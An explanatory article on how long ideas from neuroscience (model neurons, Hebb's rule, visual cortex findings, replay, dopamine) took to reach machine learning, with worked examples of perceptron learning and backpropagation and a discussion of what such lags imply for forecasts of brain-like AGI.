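# Time lags between neuroscience findings and their use in machine learning

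## Brains, artificial networks and why the delay between them matters

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its most successful systems are artificial neural networks, which take their name and part of their design from the brain. Over the past eighty years, a number of ideas have appeared in both neuroscience and machine learning, often with decades between the neuroscientists' discovery and engineers' use of something similar. Historians of science ask how long these gaps were, what caused them, and whether the earlier discovery contributed much to the later invention. Forecasters ask the same questions because some of them expect the first machines with general human-level intelligence to work roughly the way the brain does.

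### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specializes in signaling. It collects input from other neurons, and when the combined effect pushes the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a fiber to the neurons it contacts. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second and is all-or-nothing, so stronger input usually produces more spikes rather than bigger ones. Neuroscientists therefore often summarize a neuron's activity by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. A cell in the visual part of the brain might fire a few times a second while an animal faces a blank screen, and fifty times a second when a bar of light at a particular angle crosses a particular spot. The firing rate leaves out the exact timing of the spikes, which matters for some jobs, such as working out where a sound came from. But most of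 the classic findings that people connect with machine learning are about rates.

A synapse is the junction where one neuron contacts another. When a spike arrives there, the sending cell usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell either more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). Some synapses are much stronger than others, and their strength changes with experience. Most neuroscientists think these changes are the main physical basis of learning. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a single neuron can have thousands of synapses.

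The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. Its visual area, the visual cortex, is at the back of the head and handles input from the eyes. The hippocampus lies deeper and is essential for forming new memories of events and places. Dopamine is a chemical closely linked to reward, which small groups of neurons in the midbrain release across wide areas of the brain.

### Artificial networks and how they learn

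An artificial unit is a small calculation that loosely imitates a neuron. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and puts the total through a simple function to get its output. The weights correspond to the strengths of synapses, with positive weights for excitatory synapses and negative weights for inhibitory ones. For example, if the inputs are 1, 0 and 1 and the weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.8, the total is 1.3. A unit that outputs 1 when the total exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise, would output 1 here. If the middle input were 1 instead of 0, the total would drop to 0.3 and the output would be 0.

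Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a unit of this kind in 1943. According to neuro4ml, an online neuroscience course for people who work in machine learning, theirs was essentially the modern unit, except that its signals were either on or off and its weights were either plus or minus one. Most units today give a graded output, which is more like a neuron's firing rate than a single spike.

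A network joins many units together, usually in layers. In a network that recognizes objects in photographs, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, each later layer works on the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer gives a score to each possible answer ("cat", "truck"). Networks with many layers are called "deep", hence the term "deep learning". A network stores what it has learned in its weights, and this may be the least disputed idea that machine learning took from neuroscience. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in The Transmitter that otherwise stresses how far the two fields have drifted apart, puts the storage of information in connection weights first among the principles AI took from studying the brain.

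A network learns its weights in training rather than having them set by hand. Training normally starts from random weights and a measure of error, the loss, which is large when the network's answers are far from the right ones. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it.

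If a network has only one weight, set to 2, an input of 3 gives an output of 6. The right answer is 9, so the squared error is (9 − 6)² = 9. At that weight, the squared error falls at a rate of 18 per unit increase in the weight, so a step size of 0.01 raises the weight by 0.18, to 2.18. The output is now 6.54 and the squared error is about 6.05. Real training repeats this step a very large number of times, over many examples, adjusting up to billions of weights at once.

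The hard part is knowing which way to move a weight in an early layer, since it affects the error only through all the later layers. One could nudge each weight in turn and rerun the network, but a network with a billion weights would need a billion runs for a single step. Backpropagation gets all the answers in one backward pass. It starts at the output, where it is easy to calculate how the error would change if each unit's output changed a little. It then works back through the connections, using their weights to calculate the same thing for each earlier layer until it reaches the first. A weight's contribution to the error is the signal that came in along its connection multiplied by the sensitivity of the error to the unit at the far end. Mathematically, this is the chain rule from calculus, with the steps in an efficient order.

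Backpropagation is central to modern machine learning. It trains layered networks of adjustable connections, the most brain-like part of the field, but nobody found the method itself in a brain. According to neuro4ml, David Rumelhart and colleagues, whose 1986 paper made backpropagation famous, acknowledged that it was not biologically plausible. The obvious way for a brain to do it would be to have a second set of connections carrying error signals backward, each exactly as strong as the matching forward connection. Neuroscientists have observed nothing like that. Whether brains achieve something similar by other means is still an open research question.

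Reinforcement learning is a different setting for learning, though it often uses the same kind of network. The system, or agent, takes actions and receives a numerical reward, but it is not told which action would have been right. It has to find out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over the long run, including those whose reward comes only much later, such as a sacrifice in chess.

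### Brain-like AGI and the question of delay

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do, or work out how to do, more or less any intellectual task that a person can. Brain-like AGI is AGI that uses learning and decision algorithms similar to the brain's, whether its builders copied those algorithms or reinvented them. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes limits this similarity to high-level algorithms and data structures, excluding low-level details such as spiking neurons. A brain-like AGI could therefore run on ordinary chips and have no parts that resemble biological cells.

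A trained network is full of intricate detail that no person designed, but the algorithm that produced it is comparatively simple. Byrnes argues in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) that much the same is true of the cortex and some other large parts of the brain. If so, engineers would need to understand how those parts learn but could ignore most of what an adult brain has learned, which makes the project seem less hopeless than rebuilding the brain. Byrnes says that most evolutionary psychologists, among others, would probably disagree, because they think the cortex has a good deal of specialized structure built in.

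Brain-like AGI is only one route to AGI, and most people in the field are not counting on it. The large language models that now lead the field use the transformer, a 2017 network design that draws little on what neuroscientists know about brain circuits. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that such models will never become AGI, but guesses that probably more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance see them as on a smooth path to superintelligence. If the majority is right, AGI could arrive without further help from neuroscience, and forecasters could learn little about the date from the history of borrowing from the brain. That history matters much more if language models stall, or if somebody gets a brain-like system working first.

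Engineers first trained an image-recognition network with backpropagation roughly thirty years after the first recordings from individual cells in the visual cortex that inspired such networks. If neuroscientists worked out in 2030 how the cortex learns, brain-like AGI would arrive around 2060 with the same delay. Forecasters ask about these lags because, if they last decades, a brain-like system might be decades away even after the key discovery.

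In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes guesses that once researchers have a complete algorithm, writing it efficiently, debugging it and training it will add "only a couple years", far less than thirty. On that view, nearly all the uncertainty is about how long the discovery will take, and he wouldn't rule out either five years or a hundred for understanding the learning parts of the brain. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, comes to a similar view from the recent history of AI. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, its first big commercial success. Alexander thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they would not have to do again for a new method. But he counts from an invention within machine learning. If the next big idea comes from a neuroscience laboratory, there may be an additional wait before anyone turns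 it into an algorithm.

### The common story

The evidence for long delays comes from a story that neuroscientists and AI researchers both tell about their shared past. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop convened by the US National Science Foundation, gives an especially strong version. It opens with the claim that the major leaps in AI "share a common origin: neuroscience", and adds that each leap came from a specific finding about the brain, which led to a specific insight that engineers turned into an algorithm. Milder versions are common. Speakers at a US National Academies workshop said that the brain's architecture had inspired machine learning "in many ways" (*The Bidirectionality of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

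Three examples come up often, in vision, memory and reward. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex and found that many responded to simple patterns, such as a bar at a certain angle, in one small part of the scene. Convolutional networks, which transformed computer vision, have a similar organization and search for the same small patterns all over an image. When a rat rests or sleeps, its hippocampus repeats patterns of activity from recent experience. Some reinforcement learning systems also store their past experiences and train on them again, a technique called experience replay. Certain dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, and many reinforcement learning algorithms learn from a very similar quantity.

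The resemblances are real, but they don't establish who learned what from whom, and informed people can disagree about them. Zador and colleagues include attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, on their list and trace it to the principle that the cortex directs its limited resources to the inputs that matter. According to The Transmitter's essay, attention in transformers and attention in people have little in common beyond the word. A transformer assigns a strength to the relationship between every pair of words in a text, whereas a person selects what to process according to expectations and intentions. Finding out where the engineers got the idea requires knowing what they had read and whether it changed what they built.

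By that test, vision, replay and dopamine are three different cases. The engineers behind convolutional networks based their design on the layout of the visual cortex, so it makes sense to measure how long the idea took to reach them. Engineers and neuroscientists seem to have arrived at replay separately, so the years between the two discoveries don't measure how long an idea took to spread. With dopamine, the algorithm came before the brain finding, so the calculated lag is negative. Computer scientists had worked out the mathematics of learning from reward, with some help from older experiments on animal behavior, before neuroscientists used it to interpret their recordings.

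## What counts as a lag, and what counts as influence

An idea about the brain usually reaches machine learning in stages, so the time it took can be measured in more than one way. Four dates describe most cases. The *finding* is a published experimental result about the brain, dated by its first clear report. (A theory about the brain gets its own date, since it can come years before or after the evidence.) The *first model* is the first computer model or algorithm that contains the idea, whether or not it was useful. The *first working use* is the first system that does a practical task with the idea in it. *General use* begins when the idea becomes a standard part of leading machine-learning systems. A lag is the number of years from the finding to one of the three later dates, and is only meaningful if that date is specified.

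In a hypothetical case, a physiologist finds cells in a bat's brain that respond to an echo only if it follows the bat's call after a particular delay.

| Date | Event | Years since the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 1970: the physiologist reports the cells | 0 |
| First model | 1982: a graduate student simulates them, using a few artificial sounds | 12 |
| First working use | 1997: a company sells a fish-finder that uses the method | 27 |
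| General use | 2015: every leading speech recognizer includes it | 45 |

All three lags are correct, so someone could quote 12 years to show that brain research quickly becomes useful, or 45 to show that AGI is far away. The 15 years between the student's program and the fish-finder may have had nothing to do with neuroscience, if the company was just waiting for cheaper chips. Every lag would also grow by six years if a historian found a clear report of the same cells from 1964.

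Published claims often fail to separate these dates. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) describe a "multi-decade gap" between Hubel and Wiesel's discovery and "the development and application" of convolutional networks. That phrase combines at least two of the later dates. The usual figure of about thirty years for these networks is the lag to first working use.

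### Seventeen years in medicine

Medical researchers have studied lags for much longer, but they haven't agreed on when a lag starts and ends. Writers on health policy often state that research takes 17 years on average to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that measured these lags and found that three sets of researchers had arrived at 17 years by measuring different things.

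Balas and Boren estimated the time from original research to use in practice by adding up other people's figures for the separate phases. Grant and colleagues took five advances in the care of newborn babies and traced the papers behind them back through four generations of citations. Those citations spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant (which helps premature babies' lungs stay open), 21 for intravenous feeding and 17 for the other three. Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit on the time from discovering a drug to selling it, with an average of 12. The three studies measured different intervals, so we can learn almost nothing from their agreement on 17 years. Balas and Boren's total was also uncertain, because one of its phases was itself an estimate of 6 to 13 years. Morris and colleagues found that allowing for that range makes the total anything from 17 to 23 years.

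Other studies in the review used other endpoints and got very different answers. One found a lag of three years from a patent to a new drug. Another found an average of 28 years between the science that made a drug possible and its arrival on the market, with a range of 11 to 67. Morris and colleagues suspect that the 17-year figure recurs partly because citation indexes and people's memories don't go back far enough to catch the longest lags. Even so, according to *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020), the idea of a 17-year average gained considerable traction after their review came out.

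Comparing the thirty-year lag for convolutional networks with the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT doesn't show that delays are shrinking, because the five years start with an algorithm and end with a commercial success.

### Transfer, convergence and reverse flow

A neuroscience finding that came before a similar algorithm may not have influenced it. In a *transfer*, as with vision, the builders of an algorithm knew the finding and it changed what they built. In a *convergence*, as seems to have happened with replay, engineers and neuroscientists reached the same idea separately, and the years between them show at most how hard it was to reach from each side. In *reverse flow*, as with dopamine, the algorithm came first and neuroscientists then used it to explain the brain. Some researchers now recommend reverse flow as a strategy. *From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025),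 for example, urges neuroscientists to investigate which principles behind generative AI also operate in brains.

People who write about the fields' shared history don't always distinguish influence from independent discovery. In their 2026 paper, Zador and colleagues list the dopamine finding among the origins of AI's major leaps. In the same sentence, they say the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto "had independently formalized the same signal". If Sutton and Barto worked independently, their work isn't an example of engineers learning from the dopamine finding.

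### Four tests of transfer

The easiest evidence to collect is a citation of the finding in the paper that introduced the algorithm. It shows that the authors knew about the finding, but not that they used it. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of digital computers has only one citation, as The Transmitter's essay points out, and it is to McCulloch and Pitts's paper on the neuron. That paper presented a theory rather than an experimental finding, and few people would call the computers that followed brain-like. A missing citation doesn't prove much either. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), a review by four researchers at the AI company DeepMind, says that engineers have often drawn on neuroscience without acknowledging it.

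The inventor's testimony can fill the gap. Yann LeCun, who built the first practical convolutional network, co-wrote a 2022 paper with Zador and 25 others which states that Hubel and Wiesel's work inspired such networks. Testimony is weaker when it comes decades later, from someone with a stake in the answer, or from someone other than the inventor. Hassabis and colleagues write that theories about the brain's memory systems "directly inspired" experience replay. Two of them helped build the Atari-playing program that made the technique famous in 2015, but the technique dates from the early 1990s, so their testimony is good evidence of why DeepMind adopted it but poor evidence of its origin.

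Comparing a method with the biological detail is a check for influence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. A shared quirk is good evidence, just as manuscript scholars infer that one scribe copied another when both make the same odd mistakes. A shared feature that any decent solution would need is much weaker evidence, because engineers and evolution may have faced the same problem. A poor match doesn't rule out influence, since people can learn from a finding and then depart from it. For example, Harvard cognitive neuroscientist Samuel Gershman accepts that studies of the visual system inspired convolutional networks, even though the networks use identical filters everywhere in the image, which contradicted the recordings (Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*).

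It is much harder to work out whether the idea would have come anyway. This test is about how much a transfer mattered, since a finding that brought an invention forward by two years could pass the other three tests as easily as one that brought it forward by thirty. The best evidence is that someone else reached the same idea without knowing the finding. It also helps to know how long the inventors had the data before they had the idea. Gershman gives this delay as one reason for thinking that animal experiments only weakly inspired reinforcement learning.

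### The argument that neuroscience drives AI

Hassabis and colleagues think that the space of possible designs for human-level AI is vast and that very few of those designs would work. The human brain is the only existing proof that any of them does, so studying it should help by suggesting new algorithms and validating old ones. If an algorithm performed disappointingly but turned out to be central to how the brain works, they would put more effort into it. Zador and colleagues, who call neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI, add that evolution has already done much of the searching, over more than 500 million years, and that engineers can use the results.

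Zador and colleagues respond to the common objection that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. They point out that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that modern aircraft designers aren't trying to match birds, whereas many AI researchers are trying to match people. Someone building a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would be wise to study how birds do it. This is a good reason to study whatever animals can do and machines can't, but it doesn't show that copying an animal's mechanism is the quickest way to match its performance.

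Both papers are more cautious in their details than in their headlines. Hassabis and colleagues admit that neuroscience has rarely supplied complete solutions that engineers could re-implement, and that it has mostly raised useful questions and provided "initial leads". Zador and colleagues say the greatest challenge is to identify which details of the brain matter for AI.

### The innocent eye

Gershman doubts that anyone can meet that challenge by studying the brain alone. He argues this at greater length in *Just looking* (Gershman, 2021), which takes the phrase "innocent eye" from the Victorian critic John Ruskin. Ruskin told painters to see patches of color as an infant would, without knowing what they stood for. Gershman thinks neuroscientists can't look at their data that way. Hubel and Wiesel found their edge-sensitive cells by accident, when the edge of a glass slide cast a faint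 shadow on a cat's retina, but they could recognize what they had found only because they already knew what an edge was.

The edge detector may not have been quite the right concept, either. Some of these cells fire less when the edge extends beyond their receptive field (the patch of the scene a cell responds to), which is odd for an edge detector. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard trained a simple network to predict visual input and found that it developed both the preference for edges and the weaker response to long ones. They proposed that the cells signal prediction errors, and a long edge is easy to predict from its surroundings. Gershman says they reached this explanation by thinking about what problem the brain had to solve, and that studying the recordings more closely wouldn't have been enough.

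He makes the same argument about software that searches for patterns automatically. One group used an algorithm to break down brain-scan responses to sound into six components, without specifying what to look for. Four tracked acoustic features such as pitch, one tracked speech and one tracked music. The result was convincing because the researchers already had those concepts. If a component had matched nothing they knew, they would have had no way to tell whether it was a discovery or meaningless.

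In the podcast debate *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman* (Brain Inspired, 2021), Gershman argues that brain data may not be much use to engineers who collect it without a computational theory. If they have the theory, they can build it straight into an algorithm, and it isn't clear why they need the brain. He also argues that the theories have mostly come from outside biology, with neuroscientists borrowing from information theory, statistical physics and reinforcement learning. He concludes that AI researchers were "loosely inspired by the brain" while ideas mostly flowed the other way. He agrees that inspiration has to be loose, because nobody could transfer every detail, but he worries that the word then stops meaning anything.

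The innocent-eye argument seems right about where theories come from. The dilemma is less convincing, because it assumes that the engineer has one theory, when the usual problem is having too many. An engineer with ten plausible learning rules, each needing a year's work, would like to know which is closest to the brain's, even if neuroscientists invented none of them. Gershman largely accepts this. He proposes looking for convergence instead of inspiration. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, that is a good clue, though not proof, that the algorithm is on the right track for human-like intelligence. This is very close to what Hassabis and colleagues call validation. *Brain-AI convergence* (2026) applies this idea, listing four features that AI shares with parts of the brain, such as learning from prediction errors, and advising AI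 designers to move still closer to the brain on those points.

But Gershman's own argument makes convergence weaker evidence than it looks. If neuroscientists can only see what their theories prepare them for, and they get many of their theories from AI, they will tend to find AI's algorithms in the brain. In Brain Inspired's *BI 187* (2024), a recorded conference panel, moderator Paul Middlebrooks joked that the brain had been a Boltzmann machine (an early type of neural network) twenty years before, then a convolutional network, and was now a transformer. Jonathan Pillow, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, replied that current models at least make quantitative predictions about what neurons do. Such predictions help, but a match between brain and algorithm is still the strongest evidence when neuroscientists recorded the pattern before anyone knew the algorithm, or when rival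 algorithms had a fair chance of fitting better.

People disagree about whether ideas flowed mostly from neuroscience to AI or the other way, partly because they define "neuroscience" differently. Hassabis and colleagues use the word in the widest sense, including psychology, which lets them count reinforcement learning as a contribution to AI. In the podcast debate, Gershman said he meant "actual biology". If a finding has to be about the brain itself, experiments on animal behavior don't qualify, however much they influenced engineers. Knowing which way most ideas flowed also wouldn't settle how much neuroscience influenced AI. Neuroscientists could have taken nine ideas from AI and contributed only one, and that one might have mattered enormously.

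### Can a loose hint narrow the search?

Defenders of neuroscience can accept that inspiration is loose and still call it useful. Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who also worked at DeepMind, described the field's ideas in the debate as "seeds", only some of which will grow into something that works at scale. Gershman liked this description and compared neuroscientists' suggestions to parenting advice, which is better treated as a list of things to try than as a set of rules. Machine-learning researcher Zhi-Hua Zhou makes a similar argument in *Inspired, but not mimicking* (2022), that neuroscience can suggest what to tackle but mathematics and engineering usually have to supply the method.

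Even a loose hint from neuroscience could greatly shorten the search for a working design. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 candidate designs works, and a team needs a year to try each. Trying them in random order takes about 500 years on average. If a neuroscientist picks 50 to try first, and the right design is certain to be among them, the average falls to about 25 years. If the chance that it is among them is 50%, the average is about 275 years. If the neuroscientist picks no better than at random, the chance is 5% and the average is still about 500 years.

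So a vague hint that is wrong half the time can still save nearly half the work. A hint is useless only if it does no better than chance. Loose inspiration can therefore mean something, but the claim that it does depends on its track record. Lists of successes can't establish that record because they leave out the hints that led nowhere. Bets that people made in advance would be better evidence.

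On a 2024 panel, Tony Zador recalled that as a graduate student he had looked for what artificial networks were missing and had chosen dendritic computation, the processing in the branches where a neuron collects its input. He concluded that it wasn't the key missing ingredient. Hassabis and colleagues predicted much more broadly in 2017 that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable", and named efficient learning and planning among the areas where they would help. The transformer came out the same year. Language models have since become far better at learning from a few examples, mostly through scale and with little obvious help from neuroscience.

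That is a poor start, though two bets are too few to estimate a success rate. Zador told the panel that all the significant advances except transformers had come from looking deeply at neuroscience. Alex Pouget, who co-signed the 2022 paper with him, objected that the examples were 40 or 50 years old and that for the past 30 years the influence had been "a one way highway" from AI to neuroscience. Zador expects engineers to turn back to the brain when their current methods stop improving, perhaps starting with its low energy use. He may be right, but his prediction will be hard to check until those methods stop improving.

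## From model neurons and Hebb's rule to networks with many layers

A modern neural network needs units that behave a bit like neurons, connections whose strengths can change, and a method for changing those strengths across many layers. Neuroscientists contributed a good deal to the design of the units, something to the idea of changing the connections, and almost nothing to the method. People who focus on different parts of this history can therefore reach very different conclusions about how much AI drew on neuroscience.

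### All-or-none firing and the first model neuron

Between 1912 and 1914, the Cambridge physiologist Edgar Adrian published evidence that a nerve fiber either fires fully or doesn't fire at all. He drugged a stretch of nerve so that impulses faded as they crossed it, and found that any impulse reaching the other side returned to full size in the untreated nerve. The size of an impulse therefore depended on the fiber, not on the stimulus. In 1926 he and Yngve Zotterman recorded from single sensory fibers and found that a harder pull on a muscle produced more impulses per second, not bigger ones.

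McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, based their theory on the all-or-none firing of neurons. Because a neuron either fires or stays silent, much as a statement is either true or false, they thought the methods of logic should work on networks of neurons. They assumed that a neuron fires when enough of its excitatory synapses are active at once, and that a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. They also assumed that the only significant delay is at the synapse and that the wiring never changes.

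In modern notation, a unit with no active inhibitory input fires if

n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ + … ≥ θ

Here x₁ is 1 if the first input neuron fired one time step earlier and 0 otherwise, n₁ is the number of synapses that neuron makes on the unit, and θ is the threshold. The number of synapses acts as a weight.

Neuron C computes AND if neurons A and B each make one excitatory synapse on it and its threshold is 2. If only one of them fires, the total input is 1 and C stays silent. If both fire, the total is 2 and C fires one step later. Lowering the threshold to 1 turns C into an OR. With the threshold still at 1 and B's synapse made inhibitory, C computes "A and not B".

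McCulloch and Pitts proved that a network of their model neurons can compute any logical condition on its recent inputs, provided the condition is false when all the inputs are inactive. As an example, they designed a small network that reproduces a known illusion in which a cold object feels hot when it touches the skin briefly.

McCulloch and Pitts begin with the all-or-none character of nervous activity, and their whole argument depends on it. This is a clear transfer from neuroscience, although they were trying to explain the mind, not to build a machine. A citation search would miss it, because their paper cites only three works, all on logic.

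### Hebb's rule was a theory

If the wiring of a network is fixed, somebody has to design it. McCulloch and Pitts did consider learning, imagining a connection that is ineffective at first and becomes a working synapse if it is active when the neuron fires. They then proved that a network with fixed wiring could do the same thing if it contained loops, so they could leave changing synapses out of the rest of their theory.

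Donald Hebb, a psychologist at McGill University, made changing synapses central to his. Hebb (1949), in *The Organization of Behavior*, saw promise in mathematical models like McCulloch and Pitts's, but thought that they had so far had to "simplify the psychological problem almost out of existence". He proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes it better at doing so. He put this in words, but the usual formula is

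Δw = η × x × y

where x is the activity of the sending cell, y is the activity of the receiving cell, Δw is the change in the strength of the connection, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.1 and both cells fire (x = y = 1), a connection of strength 0.5 rises to 0.6. If either cell is silent, it stays at 0.5. The formula ignores timing, although a cell that helps to fire another must fire slightly before it. Neuroscientists later found that many synapses are sensitive to this order, which they call spike-timing-dependent plasticity.

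Hebb called his starting point "a bald assumption" and admitted that the general idea was old. He suspected that learning enlarged the small swellings where a fiber touches the next cell, but said there was no direct evidence for this. *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* (Brown, 2020) traces the idea to Hebb's 1932 M.A. thesis, which he based on Ivan Pavlov's conditioning experiments and Charles Sherrington's work on reflexes. Neither Pavlov nor Sherrington had watched a synapse change, and Hebb inferred from how animals and their reflexes behaved that synapses must change.

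Hebb had better evidence for another part of his theory. In 1934 Rafael Lorente de Nó published his discovery of closed loops of neurons in the brain. Hebb, who had given up on explaining perception, realized that activity could travel around such loops after a stimulus ended, perhaps long enough for synapses to change. Lorente de Nó had found the loops in the mid-1920s. According to Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, he waited to publish because his teacher, Santiago Ramón y Cajal, had warned him that it could damage his career. A lag measured from publication leaves out this delay. But machine-learning researchers mostly took the synapse rule from Hebb's book, and that rule owed little to the new anatomy.

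Rochester, Holland and colleagues (1956) also simulated Hebb's theory before it had experimental support. In *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*, they tested the theory and a later version by Peter Milner on an IBM 704 computer. Groups of cells that fired together formed in a disorganized network, much as Hebb had predicted, but they didn't yet behave quite as the theory required.

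Ten years later, Terje Lømo told a physiology meeting in Finland that rapid stimulation could strengthen a pathway in the hippocampus for hours. *Long-lasting potentiation of synaptic transmission in the dentate area* (Bliss and Lømo, 1973) was the first detailed study of this effect, now called long-term potentiation. Bliss and Lømo stimulated a bundle of fibers leading into the hippocampus of anesthetized rabbits with rapid trains of pulses lasting 3 to 15 seconds, then measured the response to single pulses. In 15 of the 18 rabbits, the response stayed stronger for 30 minutes to 10 hours.

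Even this didn't fit Hebb's postulate perfectly, because the receiving cells apparently didn't have to fire. Bliss, Collingridge and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation in the hippocampus*, describe how work in the 1980s mostly resolved the problem. Many of these synapses have a receptor that opens fully only when the sending cell has released its chemical and the receiving cell is already excited, though not necessarily enough to fire. Bliss and colleagues add that there was still no definitive proof that animals use long-term potentiation to learn, though few neuroscientists doubted it would come.

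### Learning from mistakes

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, thought that the logicians' networks were too precisely wired to be realistic models of brains and that Hebb's theory was too vague to make predictions. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he tried to combine the strengths of both and named Hebb as an inspiration. The simplest version of his machine had a "retina" of light sensors with random connections to a layer of association units, which fed the response units. Learning changed only the association units' influence on the responses.

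Most of the learning rules in Rosenblatt's 1958 paper were close to Hebb's. The experimenter forced the machine to give the right response, and the association units that were active at the time grew stronger. Whether the machine would have got the answer right by itself made no difference. In one variant, an experimenter could also punish wrong answers, which weakened the active units. The error-correcting rule that textbooks call the perceptron rule came slightly later and features in Rosenblatt's *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1961). In modern notation, it is

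Δw = η × (t − y) × x

where t is the output that the teacher wants and y is the output the unit gave. When the answer is right, t − y is zero and nothing changes.

Suppose a unit has to learn AND from examples. It has two inputs with starting weights of 2 and 0, it outputs 1 when the weighted sum exceeds 1.6, and η is 0.5. The full rule also adjusts the threshold, but this example keeps it fixed to shorten the arithmetic. The table leaves out inputs of 0 and 0 because they always give the right answer.

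| Inputs | Wanted | Total | Output | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 (wrong) | 1.5, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 (wrong) | 2, 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2, 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 (wrong) | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5, 0.5 |

After three corrections, the unit gets every case right. Hebb's rule would have made the first mistake worse. The first input was active when the unit wrongly fired, so the rule would have raised the weight between them from 2 to 2.5.

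Rosenblatt had little biology to draw on for this. He wrote in 1958 that neurophysiologists had supplied few relevant facts about how the brain stores or uses memories. Around 1960 Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, engineers at Stanford, reached a similar rule by another route, using gradient descent to reduce the squared error of a single unit called ADALINE. In 1971 James Albus, an engineer at NASA, applied the perceptron to neuroscience by proposing that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, learns in much the same way.

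### What one layer can't do

The perceptron rule will find suitable weights if there are any, but for some tasks there aren't. The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If a unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds the threshold θ, it has to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0, 0 must give 0, so θ can't be negative.
- Inputs 1, 0 must give 1, so w₁ is greater than θ.
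- Inputs 0, 1 must give 1, so w₂ is greater than θ.
- Inputs 1, 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ is no greater than θ.

Adding the middle two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made limits like this famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. According to The Transmitter's essay *NeuroAI*, the book triggered the first "neural network winter", a long period when few people worked on neural networks. Liu thinks the role of XOR is largely a myth. A second layer solves XOR, with one unit for OR, one for AND, and a third that fires when the OR unit is active and the AND unit isn't. Anyone who understood McCulloch and Pitts's work could have built this network in 1943.

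Researchers lacked a good way to train a network with several layers. If the output is wrong, the perceptron rule can correct the last layer, but it gives no target for the units in the middle. Widrow later recalled that his group would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. Minsky and Papert were right about networks with one layer, and nobody in the field could reply with a general method for training networks with more.

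### Backpropagation came from elsewhere

In symbols, the backward pass of backpropagation gives each earlier unit an error signal, δ, which is the sensitivity of the final error to that unit's total input:

δ = f′ × (w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …)

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the error signals of the two units it feeds, w₁ and w₂ are the weights of its connections to them, and f′ is the slope of the unit's output function, which is the rate at which its output changes with its total input. Suppose the slope is 0.25 and the unit feeds two others, with weights of 2 and −1 and error signals of 0.3 and 0.1. Its own error signal is 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.125. Each of the unit's incoming weights then changes by −η × δ × x. If η is 0.1 and the input x is 1, the weight falls by 0.0125.

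Gottfried Leibniz was using the chain rule behind this formula in the 1670s. Around 1960, control engineers such as Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson used similar backward calculations to find the best flight paths for aircraft and rockets. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, published the general method for computer programs in his master's thesis. The thesis didn't deal with neurons; he used the method to work out how rounding errors build up in a long calculation.

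Paul Werbos developed his version in the early 1970s and included it in his 1974 Harvard thesis. In recollections that Liu quotes, Werbos says he derived it by translating Sigmund Freud's theory of emotional energy into mathematics. Freud's theory was about the mind and wasn't an experimental finding about the brain.

The all-or-none model of the neuron hindered the training of networks with many layers. A McCulloch-Pitts unit jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold and is flat everywhere else. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the unit's slope, which is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so the signal disappears. Widrow gave this as the reason backpropagation wouldn't have worked on his group's units. When Werbos asked Minsky for support, Minsky reportedly replied that everybody knew a neuron was a "1-0 spike generator" and that nobody would believe two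 non-biologists who disagreed.

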